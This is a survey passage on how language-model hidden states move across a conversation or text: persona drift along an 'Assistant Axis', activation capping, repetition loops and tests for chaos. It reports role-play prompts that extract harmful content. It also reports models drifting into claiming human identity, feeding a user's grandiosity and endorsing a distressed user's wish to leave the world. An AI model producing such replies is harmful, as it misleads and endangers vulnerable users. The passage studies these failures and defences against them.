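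TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so false answers to them can be highly probable. In the three models that Lv and colleagues tested on these questions, entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while the single-state probes reached 0.59 to 0.75 and GeoFaith 0.66 to 0.80. Hidden states contain some information about falsehood that isn't reflected in the model's confidence, at least when the model reads prepared answers.

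How far this extends depends on why the statement is false. If a model saw both a misconception and its correction in training, its states may differ between the two. If it learned a falsehood the same way it learned true facts, a detector may find no difference on either axis. Checking the statement against outside sources could still catch the error, although *HD-NDEs* describes that approach as too slow for routine use at high volume.

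## Drift over a long conversation

A chatbot may begin a conversation as a cautious assistant and, a dozen messages later, claim to have a human past or encourage a user's delusion. Researchers call this persona drift. To look for it in hidden states, they record one point per reply instead of one per token.

### One number per reply

A turn here means one user message and the model's reply to it. For turn k, average the hidden states at one layer over all tokens of the reply to get a vector aₖ. Then take a direction v that stands for some trait and compute

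sₖ = aₖ · v / |v|,

which is the position of aₖ along v. Plotting s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on shows how the replies move along that direction. Like the block averages described earlier, a turn-level path can show slow movement that a token-axis path hides. The common offset of hidden states adds the same constant to every sₖ, so only differences between turns or between conversations mean anything.

Movement perpendicular to v leaves the plot of s unchanged. If v = (3, 4) and a reply averages (2, 1), then s = 2. If the next reply averages (−2, 4), the path has moved 5 units, but s is still 2.

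### Finding a direction for a trait

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The method needs only a verbal description of the trait, and the vector is the difference between two averages, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, followed this recipe for six traits in Llama-3.1-8B:

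1. A Claude model wrote five pairs of system prompts per trait (instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts) and 40 questions. One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other for its opposite.
2. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 replies per trait.
3. A judge model discarded replies that didn't show the requested behaviour.
4. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each reply, then over each group of replies. The vector v is the average for the trait minus the average for its opposite.

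Dividing by |v|² instead of |v| makes a change of 1 in the score equal to the gap between, say, the average sycophantic reply and the average honest one. The score is read from the last token of the user's message, before the model has written anything.

The scores were checked with prompts that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 10. At layer 11, chosen because it fitted best, the score closely followed the requested level for all six traits (R² of at least 0.90). This shows that the score follows an explicit instruction, whereas drift happens without one. In a trial with 246 people, those who saw the scores change from turn to turn judged the chatbot's behaviour somewhat better than those who saw one fixed set.

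### The axis between the Assistant and other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main way a model's characters differ, rather than choosing traits in advance. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive, with 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies by whether they played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers separately averaged the hidden states of the replies that played it fully and those that played it partly, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

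In a PCA of these vectors, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance. The first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues also projected the model's ordinary replies onto the components. The replies lay within 3% of the first component's range from one end, but well inside the ranges of the others.

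The Assistant Axis is the average vector for ordinary replies minus the average vector for fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, far more than chance would give in thousands of dimensions. The design partly favours such an axis, though, because the collection includes vectors for both fully and partly played roles. A model that plays a role only partly still calls itself an AI, so the vectors are bound to differ in how much of the Assistant remains.

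The untuned version of Gemma, which had no training as an assistant, gave nearly identical components when it read the tuned model's replies. The components may therefore reflect differences between kinds of text that a model learns before assistant training.

Lu and colleagues also tested the axis by adding multiples of it to the hidden states while the models generated text. Pushing the states away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human or other non-Assistant identity. Pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

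### Which conversations cause drift

For the turn-by-turn measurements, another model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The replies stayed close to the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models tested, with each of the three models that played the user.

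Random wandering can't easily explain this pattern, because averaging 100 independent random paths would cancel most of their movement, and coding conversations would wander as much as therapy ones. But the averages late in a conversation include only the conversations that lasted that long, sometimes as few as ten, so part of a late trend could reflect which conversations were still running.

Lu and colleagues then grouped the user messages by meaning. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. It moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to reflect on its own nature, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

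### Whether drift accumulates

The plots alone don't show whether each message pushes the model a little further along the axis or sets a new position. Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors with a text encoder, then used them to predict the next reply's position on the axis and its change from the previous reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before.

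These figures could arise even if the previous position had no direct effect on the next one. Suppose the latest message alone explains 65% of the variance in position, the rest is fresh noise, and the effects of neighbouring messages correlate at 0.55. The latest message would then explain about 10% of the variance in the change in position. But a slow drift could also produce them. The analysis pooled all four subjects, so knowing that a conversation was therapy would predict a low position, while noise from reply to reply would hide the small changes. Adding the previous position as a predictor would help to distinguish the two explanations.

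A stronger test is to hold the latest message fixed and vary the history. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a different direction in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a linear classifier to separate factual from non-factual yes-or-no answers in the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, then asked the same questions at different points in prepared conversations. Answers to basic science questions stayed on the same side of the classifier's boundary, but answers to questions about the conversation's subject switched sides. After a conversation about machine consciousness, for example, the claim that the model has subjective experiences moved to the factual side.

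The conversation's history matters, at least for questions related to it. Its effect can also reverse quickly. When the model read a script in which two speakers argued about whether they were conscious, the answers switched sides with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, in which the states fit whichever part the context currently calls for.

Studies of the text alone also suggest that drift has limits:

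- *Drift No More?* (2025) found that divergence from a goal levelled off during a conversation, and that reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced it.
- In 449 sessions of voice agents used in older adults' care, *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled 455 of 4,338 replies as drifting. They formed 214 episodes, so an episode lasted about two replies on average.
- *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues instead that drift can slow but never reverse while the context remains. One of Lu and colleagues' conversations is a counterexample on the axis. Qwen began by playing a criminal information broker, and a series of requests for explanations brought it back to the Assistant range, where it refused the next harmful request in half of its attempts.

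Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, seem to contradict the finding that coding conversations cause little drift. They copied real coding sessions at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and scored how closely the reply kept to the usual assistant manner. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3 after the real text than after the filler. Their drift often appeared by the first measurement instead of building up. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause is probably the kind of text rather than gradual accumulation within one session.

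The two results are compatible if the type of question affects the outcome. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, which themselves keep a model near the Assistant end. Ding and colleagues asked personal questions, which let the model depart more from its usual manner.

### Harmful replies and limits on movement

To relate the axis to harm, Lu and colleagues gave each model one of 275 role instructions and a harmless question, then a harmful request, using 2,750 such openings and 440 requests in all. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explains about 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful second replies were rare when the first reply was near the Assistant end. Far from that end, the role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances, but models playing the demon complied more often. Explicit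 instructions produced the positions in this test, so the correlation may differ for drift that develops by itself.

Lu and colleagues then limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. At several layers, they replaced each hidden state h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis and τ is the lowest position they allow. With v of length 1 and τ = 5, a state at 3 moves up to 5, and a state at 7 stays where it is.

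The paper sets τ at the 25th percentile of positions in the role-playing data and says that the average ordinary reply lies near that point. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary replies lying at the edge of the axis, unless the paper counts the percentile from the Assistant end.

Without capping, prompts that use a role to extract harmful content succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 of these prompts, which would leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Scores on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly. These results are for Qwen and Llama. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so capping may reduce harmful replies less on new prompts.

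They also replayed individual conversations with the same user messages. Without capping, Qwen told a user with worried relatives that he was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen hedged its claims and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

These effects don't prove that the axis itself controls harmful behaviour, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared pushes along role vectors with pushes along random directions. The random pushes hardly changed sycophancy in a Gemma model but noticeably reduced it in a Qwen model, so part of the effect in Qwen may be unrelated to the chosen role.

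A fixed push can also lose its effect as a conversation goes on. *Model vs. User* (2026) compared four steering methods in conversations where the unsteered model favoured universalism, meaning concern for everyone's welfare, over power. In one condition, all four methods moved the model toward power over the first three or four turns, but with one method the model had returned to its original preference by turn 7. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

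### Following the whole state

In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) record the full hidden state at the end of each user message, without choosing a direction. They measure the cosine between successive steps and how fast the states spread out as the conversation grows. They tested three models on mathematics, coding and two customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking, in which the model uses tools.

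Most average cosines were negative. Failed conversations had cosines 0.03 to 0.15 lower than successful ones in every comparison, and their states spread out more slowly. Liang and colleagues describe the failed reasoning as reversing direction and converging too early.

By both measures, successful conversations are closer to the random walk described earlier, whose spread grows steadily. Failed ones are closer to a series of independent points, where each step tends to partly reverse the one before and the spread stays constant on average.

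Liang and colleagues also used the measures to decide when a Qwen model should reason at length before acting. Success on the customer-service tasks rose from 24.1% without such reasoning to 39.6%, taking the better of two triggers in each of four settings. With the cosine trigger alone, the model reasons on the first two turns and again whenever the trigger fires, and success averages 39.4%. Reasoning on only the first two turns averages 34.9%. The other trigger fires when the states spread out quickly, which is the pattern of successful conversations, yet it still averages 38.1%. This suggests that much of the gain comes from reasoning more often at some later point, whether or not the measures detect a failure.

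### What one axis leaves out

The components of Lu and colleagues' role space together explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat replies, so most movement between replies happens outside that space. A model could stay at the same point on the Assistant Axis while becoming more flattering or less accurate.

Representing even a single character may take several directions. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) finds a direction for a persona, removes it from the hidden states, and repeats the search until it can detect no more. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied harmful behaviour that appeared in Qwen2.5 after training on different kinds of bad examples, including bad medical advice. Each kind produced a largely distinct direction, with only part shared.

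Plotting more traits doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the traits overlap. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) computed eight persona vectors, such as "solver" and "verifier", and found that they amounted to only about two to four independent directions.

### Drift in the text and drift in the states

When a plot averages hidden states over the tokens of a reply, a reply full of mystical prose will have a different average simply because its words are different. The plot may then show only drift that is already visible in the text. Lu and colleagues' regression supports this, since a small text encoder given only the user's message could predict most of the variation in position. Lampinen and colleagues found similar changes whether the model had generated its side of a conversation or processed one written by another model.

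Karny and colleagues argue that hidden states can reveal a disposition that doesn't show in the words, such as a decision to flatter the user without a change in tone. They compute their score before the reply, so the reply's wording can't affect it. But the score still depends on the earlier conversation, and a classifier that reads the same conversation might predict the reply just as well. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier might be simple. They counted hedges, expressions of preference, dashes and paragraph breaks in each reply, noted whether it committed to a definite choice, and measured its length. The main component of these six features separated drifted replies from normal ones roughly as a judge model did.

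## Repetition loops seen in hidden states

In a repetition loop, a model writes the same words over and over, often until it reaches its length limit. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that kept repeating the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place".

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) described these repetition loops, which are most common under greedy decoding, and proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, such as 90%.

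Repetition gets worse when engineers prune a model, removing parts of it to reduce the computation it needs. Lee, Park and colleagues had Llama models write 200 tokens after 50-token openings. Repetition made up most of the text in 26.6% of the full model's greedy continuations and 5.9% of those with top-p sampling. After pruning and further training, these shares rose to about 63% and 12% to 15%, respectively.

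They then gave a model the cemetery sentence several times in a row and recorded the probability of each next token. The probabilities rose quickly with each copy and levelled off near 1. In a larger test, they repeated one sentence ten times in each of 1,000 passages, and the average probability in a pruned model rose and levelled off in the same way.

The rise in token probability matters because the probabilities multiply. The cemetery sentence has about ten tokens. If each has a probability of 90%, sampling repeats the whole sentence 35% of the time. This increases to 90% of the time if each token has a probability of 99%, and to 99% of the time if each has 99.9%.

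### Periodic text, nearly periodic states

Once a loop of n tokens has started, the token at position t + n is the same as the token at position t. The hidden states hₜ₊ₙ and hₜ can still differ, because each repetition makes the context n tokens longer. In GPT-2, the position vectors make them differ even before the first layer. The question is whether the distance |hₜ₊ₙ − hₜ| shrinks toward zero as the loop repeats.

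Attention gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a 50-token opening leads into a 10-token loop, and an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the context. The opening gets half of the weight after 5 copies of the loop and a tenth after 45. Each new copy therefore changes the head's average less than the one before.

Until the context window fills, the context grows at every step, so no earlier context can return, even when the model repeats the same n tokens. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, therefore applies the word "attractor" only to the most recent tokens. If generation continues until the text before the loop drops out of the window, the visible context also repeats every n tokens. The full state is then on an exact cycle, which greedy decoding can never leave.

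In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive cycles of a loop. They used a distilled reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. In late cycles, the cosine between the two states rose to nearly 1.0, and the length of their difference fell almost to zero. The length of the difference is the stronger evidence, because the offset that hidden states share inflates cosines.

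Differences between neighbouring cycles can shrink without the cycles converging, because ever smaller steps can still add up to an unlimited distance, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Comparing every cycle with one late cycle would show whether they converge. Farid also lists convergence in hidden-state space among the measured properties of loops.

Farid also looked for returns to earlier states in GPT-2. For each text, he marked the 5% of token pairs whose final hidden states were closest, then measured what share of them belonged to stretches where two parts of the path stayed close for several tokens. Across ten prompts, the median share was 67% at temperature 0.3, 32% at 0.9 and 17% at 1.6.

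Direct measurements of the spread of states inside a loop are scarce. But a path that has converged to a loop of n tokens visits only n points, so it needs at most n − 1 principal components, or nine for the cemetery sentence. The turning angle may hardly change. If the n points are scattered, the path still turns by about 120° at each token, even when it revisits them.

Duan and colleagues call the convergence a "state collapse", which fairly describes what happens to one token's states across cycles. States at different places in the loop can't all merge, though, because they have to predict different next tokens. Only a loop that repeats a single token, such as an endless row of zeros, could shrink to nearly one point.

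### Neurons and attention heads involved in loops

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to repetition, where a neuron is one output of the activation function in a feed-forward network. In four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, they compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before a loop began with its average over the 30 tokens after, using 1,000 looping texts per model. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activation kept rising as the repetition continued. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers.

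Switching these neurons off at the start of a loop removed up to 25% of the loops in new texts, or 35% with the best settings, far more than switching off random neurons. Adding 1 to their activations in texts without loops often caused loops. Doing the same to random neurons also caused many loops, so a fairly unspecific disturbance can start one. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. The neurons seem to promote copying in general rather than a particular phrase.

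Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether all loops have the same cause. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and had it continue greedily for up to 300 tokens. In 82% of the continuations, the model fell into a loop, which they called natural. For each natural loop, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated sequence, written twice. The model then continued the same loop, this time prompted by examples.

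In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle. In loops prompted by examples, the probability started much lower and jumped around the second cycle. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts whose most probable continuation was a loop, whereas the first copy in an example prompt has no earlier text to make it probable.

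They also estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the next token of the loop over the most probable alternative. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, favoured the loop both when it arose naturally and when it was prompted by examples. In natural loops, these heads peaked only at the second cycle, when the context already contained repeated text to copy. One head in layer 8 was strongly active only in natural loops, and one in layer 10 only in prompted loops. Many heads also made small contributions in natural loops, while in prompted loops most heads were neutral and a few favoured leaving the loop.

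Mahaut and Franzon did not switch any of these heads off, so their results show which heads favour a loop but not which heads the loop depends on. The text before the loop also differs between the two settings, which could account for some of the difference between heads.

Duan and colleagues found a simpler pattern in reasoning models. Attention concentrates on the first few tokens of the context and on roughly the last 128. Thirteen copies of a ten-token loop fill those 128 positions, and most of the attention then goes to repeated text.

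*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a more extreme version of this. Under certain statistical assumptions, the final hidden state in a very long context depends only on the current token, and loops are fixed points or short cycles of the rule that maps each token to the next. Real loops can be more complicated. One of Mahaut and Franzon's examples repeats "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes." In this loop, "complexes" is followed first by "are" and then by a full stop. Greedy decoding couldn't produce both if the current token alone determined the next.

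### Loops in reasoning models

To study longer loops, Duan and colleagues wrote 700 problems that tend to cause them. Some require long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and others are puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi or logical paradoxes. Models repeated digits in numerical loops and whole sentences in statement loops:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
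| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occur in all kinds of models. Duan and colleagues trace them to calculations with long periodic stretches, such as a row of zeros, which fill the recent context and make further repetition more likely. Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models and tend to begin when a model can't solve a problem but doesn't stop. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent just before the loop, and the model attends more to their earlier uses.

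A model's hidden states may start to loop before its text does. In one statement loop, Duan and colleagues averaged the last-layer states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. The path began returning to the same few clusters while the sentences were still worded differently.

They built a warning system for statement loops on this observation. A linear classifier, trained to separate looping from normal text, gives each sentence a score xᵢ based on its average hidden state. The system then keeps a running total,

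Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the typical score of chains that don't loop. An alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, the system caught 64% to 76% of loops before they began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of chains without loops.

These results come from test sets with similar numbers of looping and normal chains. On a set of graduate-level questions, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model fell into statement loops only 6% of the time. If the 74% detection rate and 24% false-alarm rate for this model carried over to those questions, only about one in six alarms would be correct. The study compares the detector with the same detector without the waiting period, so it doesn't show whether counting "But" and "Wait" in the visible text would work as well.

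### One score for reasoning, repetition and damage

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish repetition from other kinds of generation using a single measure from brain research. They had GPT-2 medium generate 256 tokens in each of 15 trials under five conditions: reasoning prompts, prompts asking for a repeated word or phrase, very random sampling, and reasoning prompts after two kinds of damage to the last four layers. They recorded 32 hidden-state coordinates from each of four earlier layers and calculated two quantities.

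- **Persistence.** The Hurst exponent describes how fast the fluctuations of a running sum grow with the length of the window. It is 0.5 for independent values in long series and higher when deviations persist. The score is highest at 0.7, a value typical of awake human brains.
- **Changing synchrony.** They filtered each coordinate to keep swings that last 7 to 20 tokens. At each token, a number R between 0 and 1 shows how closely the 128 swings line up. The measure is the standard deviation of R over the text.

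The composite score expresses each quantity relative to its average over all 75 texts, in standard deviations, and takes the mean of the two.

| Condition | Hurst exponent | Variation in synchrony | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| Repetition prompts | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.58 |
| Very random sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.19 |
| Attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
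| Noise added to weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.19 |

The synchrony values are what chance would produce. If 128 coordinates oscillate independently, the standard deviation of R is √((1 − π/4)/128) = 0.041. All five conditions are within 0.002 of that value, and the composite score magnifies these differences by dividing them by the spread across texts. Short windows also raise the Hurst exponent, because with only 4 to 32 tokens even independent values give an exponent nearer 0.6 than 0.5.

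The repetition condition may contain few real loops. In an exact loop of 7 to 13 tokens, the filtered swings would keep a fixed relation to each other, so R would hardly vary. The measured variation was 0.039, which gives no sign of this. GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions, and Ugail and Howard don't report how many of the texts repeated themselves.

Their statistics are also inconsistent. They report a t-value of 2.48 for the comparison between reasoning and repetition, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the means and standard errors in their table imply a value near 8.

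At best, the score separates texts generated under different settings. Repetition prompts ran at temperature 0.7 and reasoning prompts at 1.0, so temperature could explain a difference between them. The damaged layers come after all the recorded ones, so the damage could affect the recordings only through the words the model wrote. A low score could come from repetition, randomness or an unusual prompt, and the score alone doesn't show which.

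### How large a push breaks a loop

If a loop is an attractor, a path pushed slightly off it should return. Under greedy decoding, a small push to a last-layer state has no lasting effect unless it changes the next token, because the model uses that state only to choose that token. Pushes at lower layers can last longer, because later positions attend to those states.

Changing a token is a larger disturbance, and doing so at the start of a loop often prevents the loop. Lee, Park and colleagues found where each loop began in the full model's texts, replaced its first two tokens with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling. Some of the drop with top-p sampling would have occurred without replacing any tokens, because sampling again rarely leads to a loop.

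Farid calculates the chance of leaving a loop once it has started. If Δ is the gap between the score of the loop's next token and that of its only likely alternative, sampling at temperature T stays in the loop at each token with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)). In a ten-token loop with a gap of 5 at every token, the text has a 6.5% chance of leaving during each cycle at temperature 1, so half of all runs leave within about 10 cycles. At temperature 0.5, the chance is 0.05%, and half of all runs leave within about 1,500 cycles.

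This formula is a property of softmax and would hold for any scores. How the gap changes as the loop repeats is more informative. If the gap grew by a fixed amount per cycle, some runs would never leave the loop at any temperature. Farid found that in GPT-2 and Pythia the gap grows and then levels off, so sampling eventually breaks every such loop, though this can take extremely long. In one run at temperature 0.55, GPT-2 entered two loops, stayed in each for more than 100 tokens, and left both. Larger models needed higher temperatures to leave the same kind of loop.

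A model that leaves a loop for one token can return to it, because the repeated text is still in the context. Farid tested three ways of breaking loops in GPT-2: raising the temperature, deleting the text back to the start of the loop, and adjusting the temperature continuously. All three removed exact loops, but none gave more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Mahaut and Franzon found that under top-p sampling with p below 0.5, nearly all texts were still repetitive, but the repeated words changed. The models left one loop and entered another, which suggests that there are many loops with neighbouring basins (the sets of starting points that lead to each loop) rather than a single attractor.

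An established loop can reasonably be called an "attractor" under greedy decoding, but under sampling the text eventually leaves it. Cycles also occur over whole texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly paraphrase their own output and found that it alternated between two versions, though they compared texts and not hidden states.

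A stricter test would start from many slightly different hidden states and check whether they converge. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for a model that refines a whole text at once from random noise. The study held the rest of the computation fixed and applied the model's feedback rule 200 times. The relative change per application fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, and small disturbances shrank even in the direction where the response was strongest. In a model that writes token by token, the equivalent test would alter the lower-layer states inside a loop by increasing amounts and measure how many cycles the path takes to return to the loop.

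## Tests for chaos in hidden-state paths

Unlike a loop, a chaotic path never returns to the same point, and a tiny difference at its start grows until it changes where the path goes. Language models can give very different answers to nearly identical prompts, so researchers have tested whether their hidden-state paths are chaotic.

### Three signs of chaos

A chaotic path stays within a bounded region, never repeats, and separates exponentially from paths that start close to it. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the separation:

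|δₜ| ≈ |δ₀| e^(λt),

where δ₀ is a very small initial difference between two paths and δₜ is the difference after t steps. For a one-variable map xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), each step multiplies a tiny difference by the slope f′(xₜ), so λ is the long-run average of ln |f′(xₜ)|. The logistic map with r = 2.5 settles at 0.6, where the slope is −0.5. Differences halve at every step, and λ = −0.69. With r = 4, λ is +0.69 for almost every start. Differences double on average, and a difference of one in a million reaches full size after about 20 steps.

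A system needs all three signs to be chaotic. Doubling a number at every step also gives λ = 0.69, but the number grows without limit. A point that moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step stays bounded and never repeats, but nearby points stay the same distance from it.

Language models show two of the signs of chaos almost automatically. Normalization inside the layers keeps hidden states bounded for any text, including random tokens. As Farid points out, no earlier full state can return while the context is growing. The case for chaos therefore depends on whether nearby paths separate exponentially.

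### Nearby prompts in a small reasoning model

In the experiment described earlier, Jaca and colleagues looked for separation between paths by comparing the greedy answers a model gave to original prompts with those it gave to slightly altered ones. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 coordinates. The prompts asked for long explanations of topics such as propulsion systems for interstellar travel, and the random change to their starting vectors had a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005. Changing the vectors instead of the words let the researchers control the size of the difference.

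In about 90% of pairs, the two versions began with exactly the same tokens. The distance between their hidden states stayed small during this stretch and sometimes shrank. When their tokens first differed, the distance jumped to its full size. The rest of the pairs followed various other patterns.

When Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to a window of the most recent tokens, the texts never diverged if the window was one token long. They diverged almost at once with a window of a few tokens, never with one of intermediate length, and after a delay when the window still included the prompt.

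With an attention window of w tokens, each layer can carry a change in the prompt at most w − 1 positions further, so 28 layers can carry it at most 28(w − 1) tokens past the prompt. If the two generated texts are still identical at that point, the difference between their hidden states becomes exactly zero, whereas in a smooth chaotic system a small difference would have kept growing.

### Whether the separation is exponential

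Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the distances, but the fits were generally poor because the distance grows in jumps. They conclude that the discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. They instead use the number of tokens before the first difference, and regard the jumps as qualitative evidence of strong sensitivity.

The architecture explains why the growth before the jump isn't exponential. As long as the two texts are identical, the altered prompt can affect a later position only through attention, across at most 28 layers, however long the text becomes. The last-layer state at one step is never the input to the next, so no factor multiplies the difference again at every token, as the slope f′ does in the logistic map.

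An exponent fitted to a jump also depends on how many tokens the fit covers. Suppose the distance rises from 0.0001 to 0.5 at a single token, a factor of 5,000. The average exponential growth rate is 0.85 per token over 10 tokens and 0.085 over 100. Starting from a smaller difference would raise both rates, whereas a true Lyapunov exponent doesn't depend on the size of a small initial difference.

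Jaca and colleagues say that the change must be larger than the rounding noise of the 16-bit arithmetic, which they put at about 0.0005, but the changes they used were no larger than that. The two figures refer to vectors at different depths, so they don't necessarily conflict. Still, the experiment comes close to measuring how the model responds to rounding error.

The most direct evidence of stretching is along the layer axis. Attention and the feed-forward part can both enlarge a small difference at nearly every layer, while normalization shrinks it. A change to one token grew over the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) claims that rounding errors also grow chaotically with depth. It distinguishes inputs where the output doesn't change at all, inputs where rounding dominates, and inputs where real differences outweigh the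 rounding. But a column (one token's states across the layers) passes through each layer only once, so it has no long-run exponent, and growth within a column doesn't show that a row (one layer's states across the tokens) is chaotic.

### Recurrence plots and dimension curves

A recurrence plot shows when a path returns close to an earlier point. Both axes are time, and the plot has a dot at (i, j) if the distance between hᵢ and hⱼ is below a threshold ε. A periodic path gives long unbroken diagonal lines, because two stretches one period apart stay close indefinitely. Independent random points give scattered dots. A random walk gives blocks along the main diagonal, because it stays near its recent positions for a while. A chaotic path gives many short diagonals, because two stretches stay close for a while and then separate.

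Jaca and colleagues set the threshold so that 3% or 5% of all pairs got a dot. In the first layer, the dots were mostly isolated, as they would be for random points. The last layer had many short diagonals of different lengths, which the researchers compare with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos from weather modelling. It also had blocks along the main diagonal, which often matched changes of subject. Stripes and grids appeared where the model wrote lists or repeated a template.

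The last observation suggests a simpler source for the short diagonals. Two list entries with the same opening format but different content would produce a diagonal that breaks off. Chance would also produce some. With dots on 3% of pairs, 1,000 independent states would have about 450 places where two dots follow each other diagonally, and about 13 where three do. A useful control would be the same plot for a human-written passage that the model only reads. The model's output doesn't feed back into its input in that case, so any short diagonals would have to come from the text.

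The correlation-dimension curves have a similar weakness. They showed the contrast mentioned earlier between a random-looking first layer and a last layer whose regularity broke down under sampling. Jaca and colleagues interpret that regularity as low-dimensional chaos, but they treat the dimension only as an indicator of structure because its value changed with the distance measure.

They do state that the dimension is orders of magnitude below 1,536. The sample limit described earlier guarantees this, since a path that fills their 3,096-token window can't show a dimension above about 7. Sampling may also disrupt the curve just by making the text less repetitive. In Farid's measurements on GPT-2, the path returned to earlier stretches much less often as the temperature rose.

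Jaca and colleagues prefer windows of successive states to single states because, in these comparisons, distances between single states fluctuated strongly, while distances between longer windows rose more clearly. Part of that improvement is ordinary smoothing, which would make any noisy curve clearer, but the preference is also consistent with the full state being the whole context. The path results come from one model, and the researchers repeated only the layer-by-layer measurements on a second, Phi-4-mini-instruct.

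### A loop without the discrete choice

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the discrete token and studied the system that remains. The main model is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It receives a fixed prompt followed by a single input vector x, and computes next-token probabilities as usual. Instead of choosing a token, the procedure averages the starting vectors of all 151,936 tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

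F(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) eᵢ, with p(x) = softmax(z(x)/T),

where eᵢ is the starting vector of token i, z(x) holds the vocabulary scores and T is the temperature. The average replaces x, and the computation runs again. Some recent inference methods, such as Soft Thinking, feed back a similar average while the model reasons.

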